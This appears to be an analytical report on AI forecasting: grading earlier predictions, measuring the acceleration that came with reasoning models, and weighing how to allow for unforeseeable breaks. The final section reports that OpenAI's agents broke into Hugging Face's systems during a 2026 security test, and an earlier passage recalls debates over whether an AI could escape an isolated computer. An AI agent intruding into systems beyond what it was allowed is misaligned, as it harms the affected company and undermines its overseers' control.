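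His largest error was to expect that AI-driven persuasion and censorship would split the internet into separate ideological camps, each with its own technology. He also expected new chip factories to end the chip shortage in 2024, but the shortage got worse. He thought AI agents would come from training language models on games such as Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, but companies trained their agents mainly on mathematics, programming and web research. Some of his predictions were too cautious. He expected AI to play Diplomacy well in 2025, but a system called Cicero did so in 2022. He also predicted hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users by 2026, and by his account there are now billions.

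*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded 35 claims about the first three years.

| Verdict | Claims about 2022 | Claims about 2023 | Claims about 2024 | All three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully right | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
| Partly right or unclear | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| All verdicts | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

(The original gives totals of 8 partly right and 6 wrong, an addition error.) The share of fully correct claims fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, as one would expect for years further ahead. The grader gave two points for a correct claim and one for a partly correct one, and reported an average of 1.43, though the figures in the table average 1.34. The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov averaged 0.82 by the same method, but his predictions were for 36 years ahead on average.

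The grader spent about an hour and relied mostly on intuition. Some claims were very loose, such as "the hype is building". The grader's list of the most impressive successes included the claim that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models. A year later, Collier counted that claim as a miss, and Kokotajlo agreed with her.

### Discounting a record noticed afterwards

If 1,000 people each guess ten coin flips, about 11 of them will get nine or more right, since the chance for each is 11/1,024. Anyone who later hears only about one of those 11 people's guesses will be impressed for no reason. Thousands of people have written about the future of AI, and readers seek out the ones whose predictions came true. Kokotajlo's essay became famous largely because it had turned out well, so its success is somewhat weaker evidence of his forecasting skill than it seems.

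The discount should be smaller than in the coin example. Very few people in 2021 wrote year-by-year accounts of the next five years, so there were not a thousand comparable essays from which to pick a lucky one. The claims were also more specific than heads or tails, and a guesser would have had almost no chance of inventing the sequence from text predictors to chatbots to agents in the right order. Kokotajlo says he reasoned about the obvious next step for each technology and was lucky to get the exact years.

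His record should be discounted further because his hits share a cause, the rapid improvement of language models, so 19 correct claims count as far fewer than 19 independent ones. The essay also gave no probabilities, and its loose wording let friendly readers match it to events.

The best way to correct for selection is a new test. If the 11 lucky guessers each call ten more flips, there is only about an 11% chance that any of them gets nine or more right again. Part of the 2021 essay can serve as such a test, because some people had picked out Kokotajlo before most of its dates arrived. Alexander writes that OpenAI hired him a year after the essay and implies that the essay was a reason. Of the 26 graded claims about 2023 and 2024, 12 were fully right, eight partly right and six wrong. This is still a good result for a story written in 2021, though OpenAI presumably hired other promising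 people in 2022 whose forecasts nobody now discusses.

AI 2027 is a cleaner test because it came out after Kokotajlo had become known for the first essay. So far, events have moved somewhat more slowly than the scenario predicted but have recognisably followed it, which is better than luck would usually produce. Kokotajlo told Collier that his record should move her opinion by an amount "certainly not zero, but not infinite". He also argued that moderates keep being wrong about AI. Among the people who were most right, he named Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who predicted in the 2000s that AGI would arrive in the late 2020s. That prediction had not yet come true, and naming Legg now repeats the selection problem, although Kokotajlo also mentioned people who had been too optimistic, including Amodei.

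His record also deserves more weight on some subjects than on others. The grader of the 2021 essay had the impression that its technical claims were more accurate than its claims about society. The two largest misses were about political behaviour and how fast factories are built. The second half of AI 2027 depends on both, since it has governments taking charge of AI companies and robots building an industrial economy within about two years.

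## Reasoning models in late 2024 as a test of surprise

AI 2027 appeared after the first reasoning models, which people forecasting a year earlier did not know about. OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024 and announced a much stronger one, o3, in December. People often call these models a surprise, and enough forecasts and measurements survive from those months to check what was surprising about them and to whom.

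### What changed

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, whereas an ordinary language model starts its answer at once. In those steps it can try a method, find an error and start again. Developers train it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems whose answers a computer can check, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) warns that the two types aren't sharply distinct. Within a few months, companies began using more reinforcement learning, using more computing power on each answer and having models write out their reasoning, which makes the gains hard to attribute to any one of these changes.

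The Epoch Capabilities Index puts models on a single scale by combining many benchmarks. The table shows successive records, using the figures Epoch AI published for 1 September 2026. Earlier editions differ slightly.

| Model | Release | Index | Gain on previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.6 | 1.1 |
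| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 1.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | 1.2 |
| o1-preview and o1-mini | September 2024 | 135.8 and 136.6 | 5.8 and 6.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 6.0 |

How far o1-preview beat expectations depends on which trend a forecaster extended. The record rose by 3.8 points between March 2023 and June 2024, or 3 points a year. At that pace it would have reached 130.7 by September, 5.1 points below o1-preview's score. But nearly all of the rise came after February 2024. At the pace of those last four months, about 11 points a year, the record would have reached 132.6, which is 3.2 points below o1-preview's score.

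Ordinary models were also still improving. An updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 134.3 in October, only 1.5 points below o1-preview. The full version of o1 had a larger lead, and GPT-4.5, the best ordinary model of February 2025, was still 5 points behind it.

The jump on FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems, looks more dramatic, from 2% to about 24% with o3, but the benchmark was less than two months old, so forecasters had no trend to extend. The higher figure also came from a test by OpenAI, which had commissioned the benchmark and had access to all but 50 of the problems and their solutions. OpenAI reported about 25%, and Binksmith and colleagues, who ran the AI Digest survey, used 24% as their best guess after allowing for the cost of running the model. In Epoch AI's own tests, o3's best score was 18.7%. That is still nine times the old record, but Epoch AI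 rates about a quarter of the problems as undergraduate level, so o3 could have earned much of its score on those.

On RE-Bench, the set of machine-learning research tasks, Epoch AI lists a record of 0.60 when the survey opened and 0.61 after o3. The first score was o1-preview's and the second was the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. The survey gave no result for o3, so the small rise doesn't measure its performance. The scores do show that an ordinary model could match an early reasoning model on this kind of work, though under different conditions. Claude had 128 half-hour attempts at each task, at a total cost of about $1,300, while o1-preview had 16 two-hour attempts for about $600. The original Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored only 0.39 with the same set-up as its successor.

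WeirdML V2 is a better example of a measure without a visible break. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools. Epoch AI found that a single straight line fitted the results best, possibly because companies had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions. But the data cover only about a year before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a moderate acceleration.

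### Forecasts before and after o3

OpenAI announced o3 while the AI Digest survey was open. This created a rough natural experiment, in which some people answered the questions without the news and others with it.

Epoch AI reports that the median FrontierMath forecast was around 30% below the final result of 40.7% before o3 was announced, and around 10% above it afterward. These differences must be in percentage points, because a median 30% lower in relative terms would have been about 28%, and Binksmith and colleagues say that o3's score of 24% had already exceeded the early median. The median was therefore about 11% before the announcement and about 51% after it.

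The later forecasters missed by about a third as much, in the opposite direction. The early forecasters had misjudged the date as well as the size of the improvement, since o3 passed the score they expected for December 2025 a year early.

Some other forecasts were even higher. On the Metaculus question *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024), which opened on 4 December 2024, the median of 15 forecasters was 65.7% at one point, and the middle half of their combined distribution ran from 52% to 78.5%. The old record was 2%, so most of them had probably heard about o3. Their median was 25 points too high, almost as far off as the survey's pre-o3 median. Epoch AI's review of the survey reports that its writer expected in May 2025 that the score would clearly pass 50%, and it lists giving too much weight to o3's release as one of two mistakes.

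In Manifold's market of the same name, the highest option covered everything from 30% to 100%, and traders came to give it an 89% chance. Someone who expected 35% had to bet the same way as someone who expected 90%. Manifold directed traders to a duplicate market with more suitable ranges. A large surprise can make a question with badly chosen ranges almost useless for comparing forecasters, even before it resolves.

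Binksmith and colleagues report that people who answered after the o3 announcement generally expected more progress, but this did not help on every benchmark. The survey's overall median for SWE-bench Verified, the software test, was seven points too high, so extra optimism there made forecasts worse. Ajeya Cotra writes in Planned Obsolescence that she had not heard about o3 when she made her forecasts, and that she overestimated nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. The news would probably have improved her FrontierMath forecast and made several others worse.

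The experiment has several flaws. People chose when to answer, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The SWE-bench Verified record also rose from 55% to 62% in December, which would have raised the later group's forecasts even without o3. The organisers updated the survey's reference figures several weeks late, and some people gave low forecasts for SWE-bench Verified because they were still starting from 55%. This probably made the measured effect of o3 smaller than its true effect. The new figure, o3's 71.7%, was also flawed because it was the best of five attempts and the survey counted only single attempts.

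### Who saw it coming

"Surprise" can mean that nobody knew about a development before it appeared, as with an accidental discovery. It can also mean that insiders knew and outsiders didn't, or that outsiders expected something similar but misjudged its date or size. Forecasters should be judged differently in each case. An outsider can't be blamed for not knowing a company's unpublished test results, but can allow for the possibility that they exist.

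OpenAI's researchers knew about o1 before the public did, and outsiders knew something about it too. Apparently shortly before o1 came out, the newsletter Strange Loop Canon published a review of its author's AI predictions. The post mentions Q* and Strawberry, names the press had used for research at OpenAI, and predicts that systems that could reason and made far fewer false statements would probably appear soon. The author wondered whether reasoning would improve in every field or only in some. This was a good question, because the evidence of faster progress since then comes mostly from mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check the answers. But the post gives no date, probability or test score, so nobody can score its prediction.

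Parts of the idea were older. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay described models that write notes to themselves, and in 2022 Steinhardt expected a better way of choosing among many generated answers. Both ideas involve using more computation on each question when answering it, as reasoning models do.

Someone looking back can find a precursor for almost any success, as with Brooks's "next big thing", so these examples don't show that o1 was easy to predict. To judge fairly how much confidence the rumours about Strawberry deserved in the summer of 2024, one would also have to count the rumoured breakthroughs and promising methods that came to nothing.

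By December, reasoning models were already well known, as o1-preview had been public for three months. The survey's respondents were surprised by how soon o3 came and how much better it was. But their median of 11% does not show how unlikely they had thought such a score was.

People had described reasoning models in advance, so this type of model did not come out of the blue. We can't tell from the medians whether o3's score did, because they don't include the probabilities needed to judge that.

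The next development was easier to foresee because o1 had shown that the method worked. State of AI Report's *Predictions* cites a 2024 forecast that an open-source model would beat o1 on reasoning benchmarks, and says that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 fulfilled it within three months. The report suggests that this was its best forecast, judged by difficulty. On the broader Epoch index, DeepSeek-R1 scored 139.7, well above o1-preview but 3 points below the full o1, so whether the forecast succeeded depends partly on which version of o1 and which benchmarks one uses.

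### Dating the faster trend

If reasoning models caused the acceleration, we would expect it to begin with o1-preview in September 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates it five months earlier. The analysis covers 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, 17 of which set a record on the index. Epoch AI fitted two straight lines meeting at one date, trying 5,000 possible dates. The best fit was 8 April 2024, when the slope rises from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The 90% interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, entirely before o1-preview's release.

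Part of the explanation may be the requirement that the lines meet. Suppose that the record was growing by 8.3 points a year, jumped by 3 points on 12 September 2024, when o1-preview came out, and then grew by 15.5 points a year. Extended backwards, the later line meets the earlier one

3 / (15.5 − 8.3) ≈ 0.42 years

before the jump, which is in April 2024. A sudden jump in September can therefore look like a steeper slope that began in spring. When Epoch AI later fitted separate lines to reasoning and ordinary models, without making them meet, the reasoning line was 4.7 points higher on the day of o1-preview's release.

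But ordinary models had also sped up. Their record rose by only 0.3 points in the year before Claude 3 Opus and by 11.1 points in the year after it. Epoch AI's figure of 6 points a year for ordinary models averages a very slow year and a fast one. Comparing that figure with the 14 points a year for reasoning models also mostly compares an earlier period with a later one, since Epoch AI counts every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model. Reasoning probably explains a large part of the speedup, but something else had already raised the pace by spring 2024.

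Other measures and methods give different results. Epoch AI found a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in METR's time horizon in October 2024. For its April 2026 report, Epoch AI fitted eight types of curve to earlier data and tested each on the next six months of results. For three of the four measures, the best description was two separate lines, with a one-off jump and a slope two to three times as steep for reasoning models. Several smoothly accelerating curves also did well, so there may have been no single date when progress sped up. Epoch AI also notes that its methods for detecting a break assume one sudden change, though the real acceleration may be more continuous.

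The essay *General capability* raises a more basic objection by comparing the index to an IQ scale. The step from 115 to 130 may not be the same increase in ability as the step from 85 to 100, because the statistical model behind the scale determines the spacing. On another reasonable scale, the same ranking of AI models might show a weaker acceleration or none. The objection is correct about the size of the change, but it matters less to a forecaster who only wants to predict the next value of the same index.

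For that purpose the faster trend has held up well. Epoch AI found that the record rose in a straight line, by 14 points a year, from September 2024 to June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 set the latest record in its data, 162.5. By 1 September, no newer model in the data had beaten that, and the line had reached about 165. The 90% range for the next record then started at about 162, so the standing record was only just inside it. The line reaches 169.9 if extended to the end of 2026. Cotra's median forecast, made in January, was 169.

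### Calling a break early

o1-preview's score of 135.8 in September 2024 gave forecasters only weak grounds for declaring a new trend. It was high but within Epoch AI's 90% range for the next record-setting ordinary model at that time, which was about 127 to 138. Epoch AI calculated this range later, with data up to February 2025. In December, o1 scored 142.7, clearly above the corresponding range, which ended at about 139.

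Even then, nobody could tell a single jump from a lasting change of slope. If progress had returned to 6 points a year after o1, the record would have been about 148.6 by 11 December 2025; at 14 points a year, it would have been about 156.4. The actual record was GPT-5.2 Pro's 155.1, much closer to the faster path. The two paths separate by 8 points a year, and new records typically fall within about 3 points of the line, so it took at least four or five months before a single new model's score could help much in distinguishing them. With data up to December 2025, a single line still fit better in 10% or 20% of Epoch AI's resampled data sets, depending on the statistical criterion.

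The more sensible choice in December 2024 was to give both paths substantial probability and shift the balance with each new record. Waiting for certainty would have meant forecasting from a trend that was too slow for most of 2025. The survey's later forecasts for FrontierMath show what can happen when people give one spectacular result too much weight.

Forecasters faced a similar choice in November 2026, when METR estimated that the pace of progress inside Anthropic had roughly doubled. According to the website Globaia, METR's benchmark evidence uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. METR's trend figure is higher than the one Anthropic had published, mainly because it includes newer, unreleased models. The estimate depends heavily on a few recent points, as any estimate of the new slope would have in December 2024. This time, outsiders also can't check the scores. The estimate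 justifies expecting faster progress than before, but not yet doubling the slope of a trend model.

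## Whether unforeseeable developments can be put into a forecast

Forecasters could study the break in the trend that came with reasoning models after it had happened. A forecast for 2030 also has to allow for breaks that haven't happened yet, and people disagree about how. Some build an allowance into the calculation, so that one probability covers everything. Others think that nobody can model an invention before it exists, and that an honest forecaster should extend the known trend and state separately that something unforeseen could overturn it.

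### The argument from invention

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the best-known argument for the second view in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, his attack on theories of where history is heading. Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* outlines the argument in three steps: the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history; no rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow; therefore, nobody can predict the course of human history. Popper thought he had shown this "for strictly logical reasons".

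The argument depends mostly on the claim about scientific knowledge. To predict next year's discovery in full, a forecaster would have to state it, and so would have made the discovery this year. The moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated this in *After Virtue* (1981) with a Stone Age conversation in which someone predicts that the wheel will be invented within ten years, and a companion asks what a wheel is. By explaining the hub, spokes and rim, the forecaster has already invented it. Similarly, anyone who could have described the exact network design behind today's language models in 2015 would have invented it two years before the paper that introduced it.

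Another argument is that nobody can work out how often unforeseeable developments happen, because there are no similar cases to count. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight called this uncertainty and distinguished it from risk, where people can work out a chance from many similar cases, as insurers do with house fires. Nassim Taleb, an essayist and former trader, calls an event a black swan if nothing in the past pointed to it, its effects are extreme, and people afterwards explain it as if they could have predicted it.

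A small calculation supports Knight and Taleb by showing that 14 years without some kind of event give almost no assurance that it won't happen soon. If the event hasn't happened in that time, the usual 95% standard rules out only rates above about 0.21 a year, the rate at which a 14-year gap would have a 5% chance. At a rate just below that limit, the event would still have a better than even chance of happening in the next four years.

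The argument from invention still leaves room for predicting social outcomes such as next year's road deaths or chip sales, as long as no new discovery changes them much. In *Do Social Events Defy Scientific Prediction?*, Morrison (1972) rejected a much broader argument by MacIntyre that would have ruled out any scientific prediction of social events.

### Experts surprised by their own field

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) adds examples of inventors who didn't foresee their own inventions. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he ran the first one. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of useful energy from the atom as "moonshine".

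Yudkowsky argues that "fifty years away" often means only that the speaker doesn't see how to do it, which feels the same two years before the invention as it does 50 years before. Progress also depends on the people who know most, so everyone else learns of it late.

Eliezer Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom agreed that human-level AI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named a robot that empties a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other named a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. The best score at the time was between 50% and 60%. Within months a paper reported about 70%, which was still consistent with the prediction but much closer to the 80% it had ruled out.

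The historical examples are good evidence that experts can't date inventions precisely, but poor evidence about how well calibrated experts are. Yudkowsky picked them because the inventions arrived, and he acknowledges that people also said "fifty years" when it was true. One reader of the essay compared such forecasts to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected wait is 20 rolls, and it is still 20 rolls just before the 1 comes up. Likewise, someone who correctly gives flight a 2% chance each year will always expect an average wait of 50 years. The chance that it arrives within two years is 1 − 0.98², or about 4%, so of 25 unrelated inventors who correctly said "fifty years", about one would succeed within two. Fermi's 10% for the chain reaction may have been reasonable too.

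### Forecasting the result without the method

MacIntyre's argument from invention rules out describing a new method in advance, but people can still put a probability on its result. His forecaster had to invent the wheel only because the prediction was about a wheel. Someone could forecast that "within ten years, two people will move a load that now takes ten" without thinking of a hub or spokes. Most questions about AI are also about results, such as a test score, a medal or a company's revenue. Yudkowsky and Christiano put probabilities on Olympiad gold without knowing what kind of system would win it, and Brooks forecast a "next big thing" without naming it.

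Some surprises were also easier to foresee than the people they surprised believed. *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, an essay posted online, reviews several misses by people who worry about dangerous AI. For years they had debated whether an AI could escape from an isolated computer, and they did not expect companies to connect early systems to the internet for profit. As far as the essay's author knew, nobody had described this future. A commenter replied that he had written about the commercial pressure to release such systems in 2015 and again in 2018, though another reader complained that the discussion was buried in chapter 22 of his book.

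This report calls a development out-of-the-blue if forecasters had neither described it nor given it noticeable probability. The exchange shows that this is hard to establish, because someone may have described the development where few people looked. The essay accepts that some developments were very hard to foresee, such as today's language models for anyone forecasting before OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019. It advises checking whether a forecast describes a world that makes sense as a whole, and watching for early signs that the usual trend no longer holds.

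### Many small inventions or one large one

Forecasters may be able to predict the combined effect of many inventions without foreseeing each one, just as an insurer can predict a year's claims without knowing whose house will burn. Programmers competing to train a small language model as fast as possible cut the time by a factor of 15 with 21 separate improvements, which each made training about 14% faster on average (1.14²¹ is about 15). If progress is the sum of 100 independent improvements, the total varies only a tenth as much, relative to its size, as a single improvement does. This holds only if no single improvement outweighs the rest.

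Christiano and Yudkowsky, whose Olympiad bet came out of this argument, disagree about whether an unforeseeable development will occur. Christiano expects many people to work on anything obviously valuable. A new technology usually attracts money while it is still worse than the one it will replace, so observers can watch it catch up. He has put the chance of a very fast transition at about 30%, meaning that the world economy doubles within one year before it has first doubled within four. Yudkowsky thinks a new insight could make earlier trends irrelevant, as the aeroplane did for anyone judging flight by the technology of 1900.

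One objection to Christiano's prediction is that it depends on how widely one defines a field. Few people were working on heavier-than-air flight in 1903, but many were working on flight if balloons and airships count. After any sudden success, a defender of smooth progress can say that the field was small and that jumps are normal in small fields. The prediction is testable only if somebody defines the field in advance.

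The history of crossing the Atlantic shows how both men could be right about the same events. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that aircraft improved year by year from 1903 but could not cross the ocean until their range reached about 1,600 miles. The first non-stop flight, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the record-holding liner, so the record for crossing the Atlantic jumped even though aircraft speed had risen gradually. Grace thinks people could plausibly have predicted the similar jump that came in 1957, when the first intercontinental missile flew. Rocket speeds were rising faster than aircraft speeds, and a rocket has to travel very fast to reach another continent. A forecaster who followed only the record for crossing the Atlantic would have had no warning of either jump.

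### How often technologies have jumped

History can supply a rate for sudden jumps in general, though not for events unlike any before. The most relevant collection is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research group expanded until April 2020. The researchers looked for inventions that might have caused a jump, chose a measure for each and collected its history. They then calculated how many years ahead of the previous trend each new result came. In their example, a measure stands at 600 units and has been rising by two units a year. Five years later it reaches 800. That gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate, so the jump is 95 years.

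They called a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything longer large. They judged by eye whether the earlier trend was clear enough for the jump to be meaningful. Grace's summary covers 37 trends (the group's main page counts 38). Ten events caused large, clear jumps and five caused moderate, clear ones. Another 48 departed from trends too irregular to judge.

| Measure | What happened | Size of the jump |
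|---|---|---|
| Energy of explosives per unit of weight, where TNT is 1 | from about 2 to about 4,500 with the first nuclear weapons in 1945 | about 7,000 years |
| Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | from over a week by ship to hours by telegraph in 1858 | 2,085 years |
| Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | the first intercontinental missile in 1957 | about 500 years |
| Warmest known superconductor (a material without electrical resistance) | from about 30 to over 90 degrees above absolute zero in 1987 | 140 years |
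| Strength of the best chess program, 1984 to 2018 | steady improvement | none over 10 years |
| Errors in recognising images | AlexNet, the 2012 network that made deep learning famous | none over 10 years |

The researchers chose these trends because they looked likely to contain jumps. About a third had at least one large, clear jump, and AI Impacts describes such figures as a loose upper bound for similar technologies.

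Turning the study into a chance per year is harder. AI Impacts reports an average of 0.001 large and clear jumps per trend per year, or about a 0.4% chance of one over four years. It also reports that 1.4% of new data points were such jumps. The Epoch Capabilities Index had 17 record-setting models in the four years to December 2025. If each had a 1.4% chance of being a large jump, the chance of at least one in four years would be about 21%. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than 50, mainly because some of the trends run for thousands of years with very few data points. It is unclear from the study which rate is the better guide for AI, where new records arrive every few months.

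Both rates also concern much larger jumps than the ones AI forecasts have missed. By the same method, OpenAI's o1-preview came between about four months and 1.7 years early on Epoch AI's index, depending on which earlier trend one extends, which is far below even the 10-year threshold. The study's changes of pace are a better comparison. The superconductor record went from rising by 0.41 degrees a year to rising by 5.7 degrees a year. After the printing press, the number of books in Western Europe doubled every 43 years instead of every 104. Grace suggests that the lasting effect of a new technology is often a faster rate of progress, which the jump only begins.

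### The biological anchors forecast

A well-known AI forecast from 2020 went wrong for a more ordinary reason than an unforeseeable event. Ajeya Cotra, who later came third in the AI Digest survey, estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the world. She based her guesses on biology, such as the computing power of the human brain, so people call the model "biological anchors". She then estimated when developers would have that much computation, and her central date was in the 2050s.

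Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports John Crox's later check of Cotra's assumptions. She expected "effective" computation, which accounts for better algorithms as well as more chips, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. She came fairly close on spending and on the price of computation. Her largest error was on algorithms, which she expected to become 30% more efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 200%.

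The review puts the gap at about 12 powers of ten. Closing it would take about 22 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and about 12 years at 10.7-fold. Correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress gives 8.3-fold growth and about 13 years, so that one number accounts for nearly the whole difference. Cotra's full model was more complicated than this rough calculation and gave later dates, but when Crox put the newer figures into Tom Davidson's updated version of it, the date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

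Cotra took her figure mainly from a paper on image recognition. Across six models from 2012 to 2019, the computation needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months, a gain of 68% a year. She reduced this to 30% because she expected algorithms to improve more slowly on a harder and less well-defined goal. On a logarithmic scale, her reduction accounts for about three tenths of the error. The rest comes from relying on a test where progress was slow, since matching a 2012 result turned out to be a poor guide to progress on the hardest tasks.

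Avoiding this error did not require foreseeing an invention. Cotra wrote at the time that she had spent less effort on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. Marius Hobbhahn, a researcher who reviewed the model two years later, thought it was overconfident because it used single values for such quantities instead of ranges. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now expect. If Cotra had presented the forecast with only a warning about unforeseeable breakthroughs, readers might now blame a breakthrough for an error that came from a badly estimated input.

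Yudkowsky had criticised Cotra's model partly because he expected a new approach to AI to make its calculations obsolete. Astral Codex Ten argues that nothing so drastic has happened, and that the change in 2024 was too small to explain the model's error. On that reading, he was right to expect earlier dates, but the reason was faster progress within the existing approach. Nobody can score Cotra's date until human-level AI arrives, so the review compares it with current opinion.

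### From a count of breaks to a probability

Someone who wants to put a number on future breaks can start by counting past ones. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, describes three changes that upset people's picture of AI: the rise of deep learning from 2012, the move to generative models after about 2019, and reasoning models in 2024. He expects many more such changes over the next decade. Three breaks in the 14 years from 2012 to 2026 give

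3 / 14 ≈ 0.21 breaks a year

With only three breaks in 14 years, the 95% range for the underlying rate runs from 0.04 to 0.63 breaks a year. Three or more breaks in that time would be very unlikely at the lowest rate in the range, as would three or fewer at the highest.

Even the count is debatable. Astral Codex Ten recognises only two changes of this kind, in about 2010 and 2024. Starting the count in 2012 also guarantees that it includes a break, and leaving that break out gives a rate of 2/14, or 0.14.

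Suppose that a trend model gives an event a 40% chance of happening by the end of 2030, four years away, and that a break would raise the chance to 80%. If the hazard rate, the chance of a first break in each year, is h, the total is

40% + 40 percentage points × (1 − (1 − h)⁴)

| Hazard rate | Chance of a break within four years | Chance of the event |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 4% | 42% |
| 5% a year | 19% | 47% |
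| 20% a year | 59% | 64% |

A similar calculation gives totals of about 46% and 77% for the historical rates of 0.04 and 0.63. It takes the chance of no break as e^(−4 × rate), which suits high rates better. Three past breaks are enough to reject the assumption that there will be none, but they leave the total uncertain by 31 points.

The 80% is also a guess. If a break would raise the chance only to 50%, even a 20% hazard rate gives a total of 46%. A break in late 2030 would also raise the chance much less than one in early 2027, so using 80% for every break is generous.

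A forecaster can also count the same breaks twice. If an index rises eight points in an ordinary year and gains an extra ten from a break about every five years, a line fitted to several decades of data will rise about ten points a year, breaks included. A forecaster who extends that line and adds two points a year for future breaks will expect 12. The two points should be added only to the eight-point trend measured between breaks.

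### Three ways to report the same belief

A forecaster who accepts the 5% hazard rate could publish the single figure of 47%, which can be graded directly with the Brier score. But readers can't see what went into it, and if the forecast turns out badly, nobody can tell whether the trend or the allowance was at fault.

Erdil's article shows why the parts matter. He calculated about a 20% chance of human-level AI by 2030 from estimates of how much computation it would take to discover brain-like algorithms. He then halved it to 10% for "model uncertainty", but added that other considerations should raise it again. Halving is correct if the model has a 50% chance of being wrong and human-level AI by 2030 is impossible if the model is wrong. But if the chance of human-level AI in that case is 30%, the combined probability is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 30% = 25%, so doubt about the model raises the forecast.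 Erdil printed both the 20% and the 10%, so readers can see the adjustment and disagree with it.

The forecaster could instead publish three figures: a 19% chance of a break by the end of 2030, a forecast of 80% if there is one, and a forecast of 40% if there isn't. These combine to the same 47%, but each can be scored separately. The table shows the squared gaps.

| By the end of 2030 | Single figure of 47% | Forecast for the case that occurred | 19% chance of a break |
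|---|---|---|---|
| No break, and the event happens | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| No break, and the event doesn't happen | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| A break, and the event happens | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.66 |
| A break, and the event doesn't happen | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

The columns measure different things, so a lower number in one column doesn't make that way of reporting better. With the log score, the last two parts add up exactly to the score for the combined outcome, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. A forecaster therefore can't game the total by splitting the forecast.

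Forecasting a break in a trend requires a definition of a break that somebody else can apply. The definition need not mention any invention. It could be that, for six months, the record on a named index stays at least six points above or below the trend line drawn today. Measuring the effect avoids Popper's argument, since nobody has to know the cause. The trend forecast itself also becomes conditional on no break occurring. Mises Wire mentions a similar defence of Marx against Popper, that Marx described tendencies rather than an inevitable future.

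One person's hazard rate will take a long time to test. Four years without a break would favour an annual rate of 5% over one of 20% by a factor of only two, and at least one break in that time would favour 20% by a factor of about three. Comparing many forecasters on breaks in many technologies would be quicker, if their definitions of a break matched.

The remaining choice is to publish 40% and add that unforeseen developments could change everything. The warning is true of any forecast, and no outcome can count against it. Forecasters can also use it to excuse misses. Suppose a forecaster gives 20 events a 20% chance each, and eight happen instead of the expected four. The forecaster blames unforeseeable developments for five of the eight and excludes them. Three of the remaining 15 events happened, which is exactly 20%, so the forecaster now appears perfectly calibrated. A scorer should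 grade the 40% as it stands and ignore the warning.

The allowance for surprises should be stated separately from the forecast, as some argue, but Popper's argument isn't the best reason. A better reason is that people can estimate the hazard rate for surprises, but the estimate is so uncertain that readers should be able to replace it with their own. Separating the allowance works only if it is stated as a number.

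### Adjusting for what a model leaves out

The AI Futures Project's approach falls between giving a single figure and a split one. The timelines forecast that accompanied AI 2027 gave each forecaster's results from two models, then an overall date that allowed for factors outside the models. Eli Lifland's models gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for an AI that could take over a company's programming, and his overall median was 2030. Using the team's new model in December 2025, he adjusted his median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown faults in the model and a possible shortage of training data.

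Publishing both dates lets readers see how large the adjustment is and, once the actual date is known, whether it helped. But the adjustment of a year and a half combines errors in the model, such as the one that spoiled Cotra's estimate, with changes in the world that no model could include. It doesn't forecast any particular event, so a reader can't tell how likely Lifland thought a data shortage was, or how much he thought one would delay the date.

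Allowing for the unknown can move a forecast in either direction. Lifland's allowance made his dates later, and Erdil's made human-level AI by 2030 less likely. Yudkowsky used the unknown to argue for earlier dates than Cotra's, since a new approach might succeed before the old one did. All three adjustments are reasonable, but the possibility of unforeseen developments doesn't by itself favour earlier or later dates, so a forecaster has to say which surprises seem likely and how they would affect the timeline.

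### Breaks that slow progress

The pauses of 2026 were a reminder that AI progress can slow down, although most discussions of breaks in AI are about sudden acceleration. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. Axios reported that on 18 August OpenAI announced it had paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

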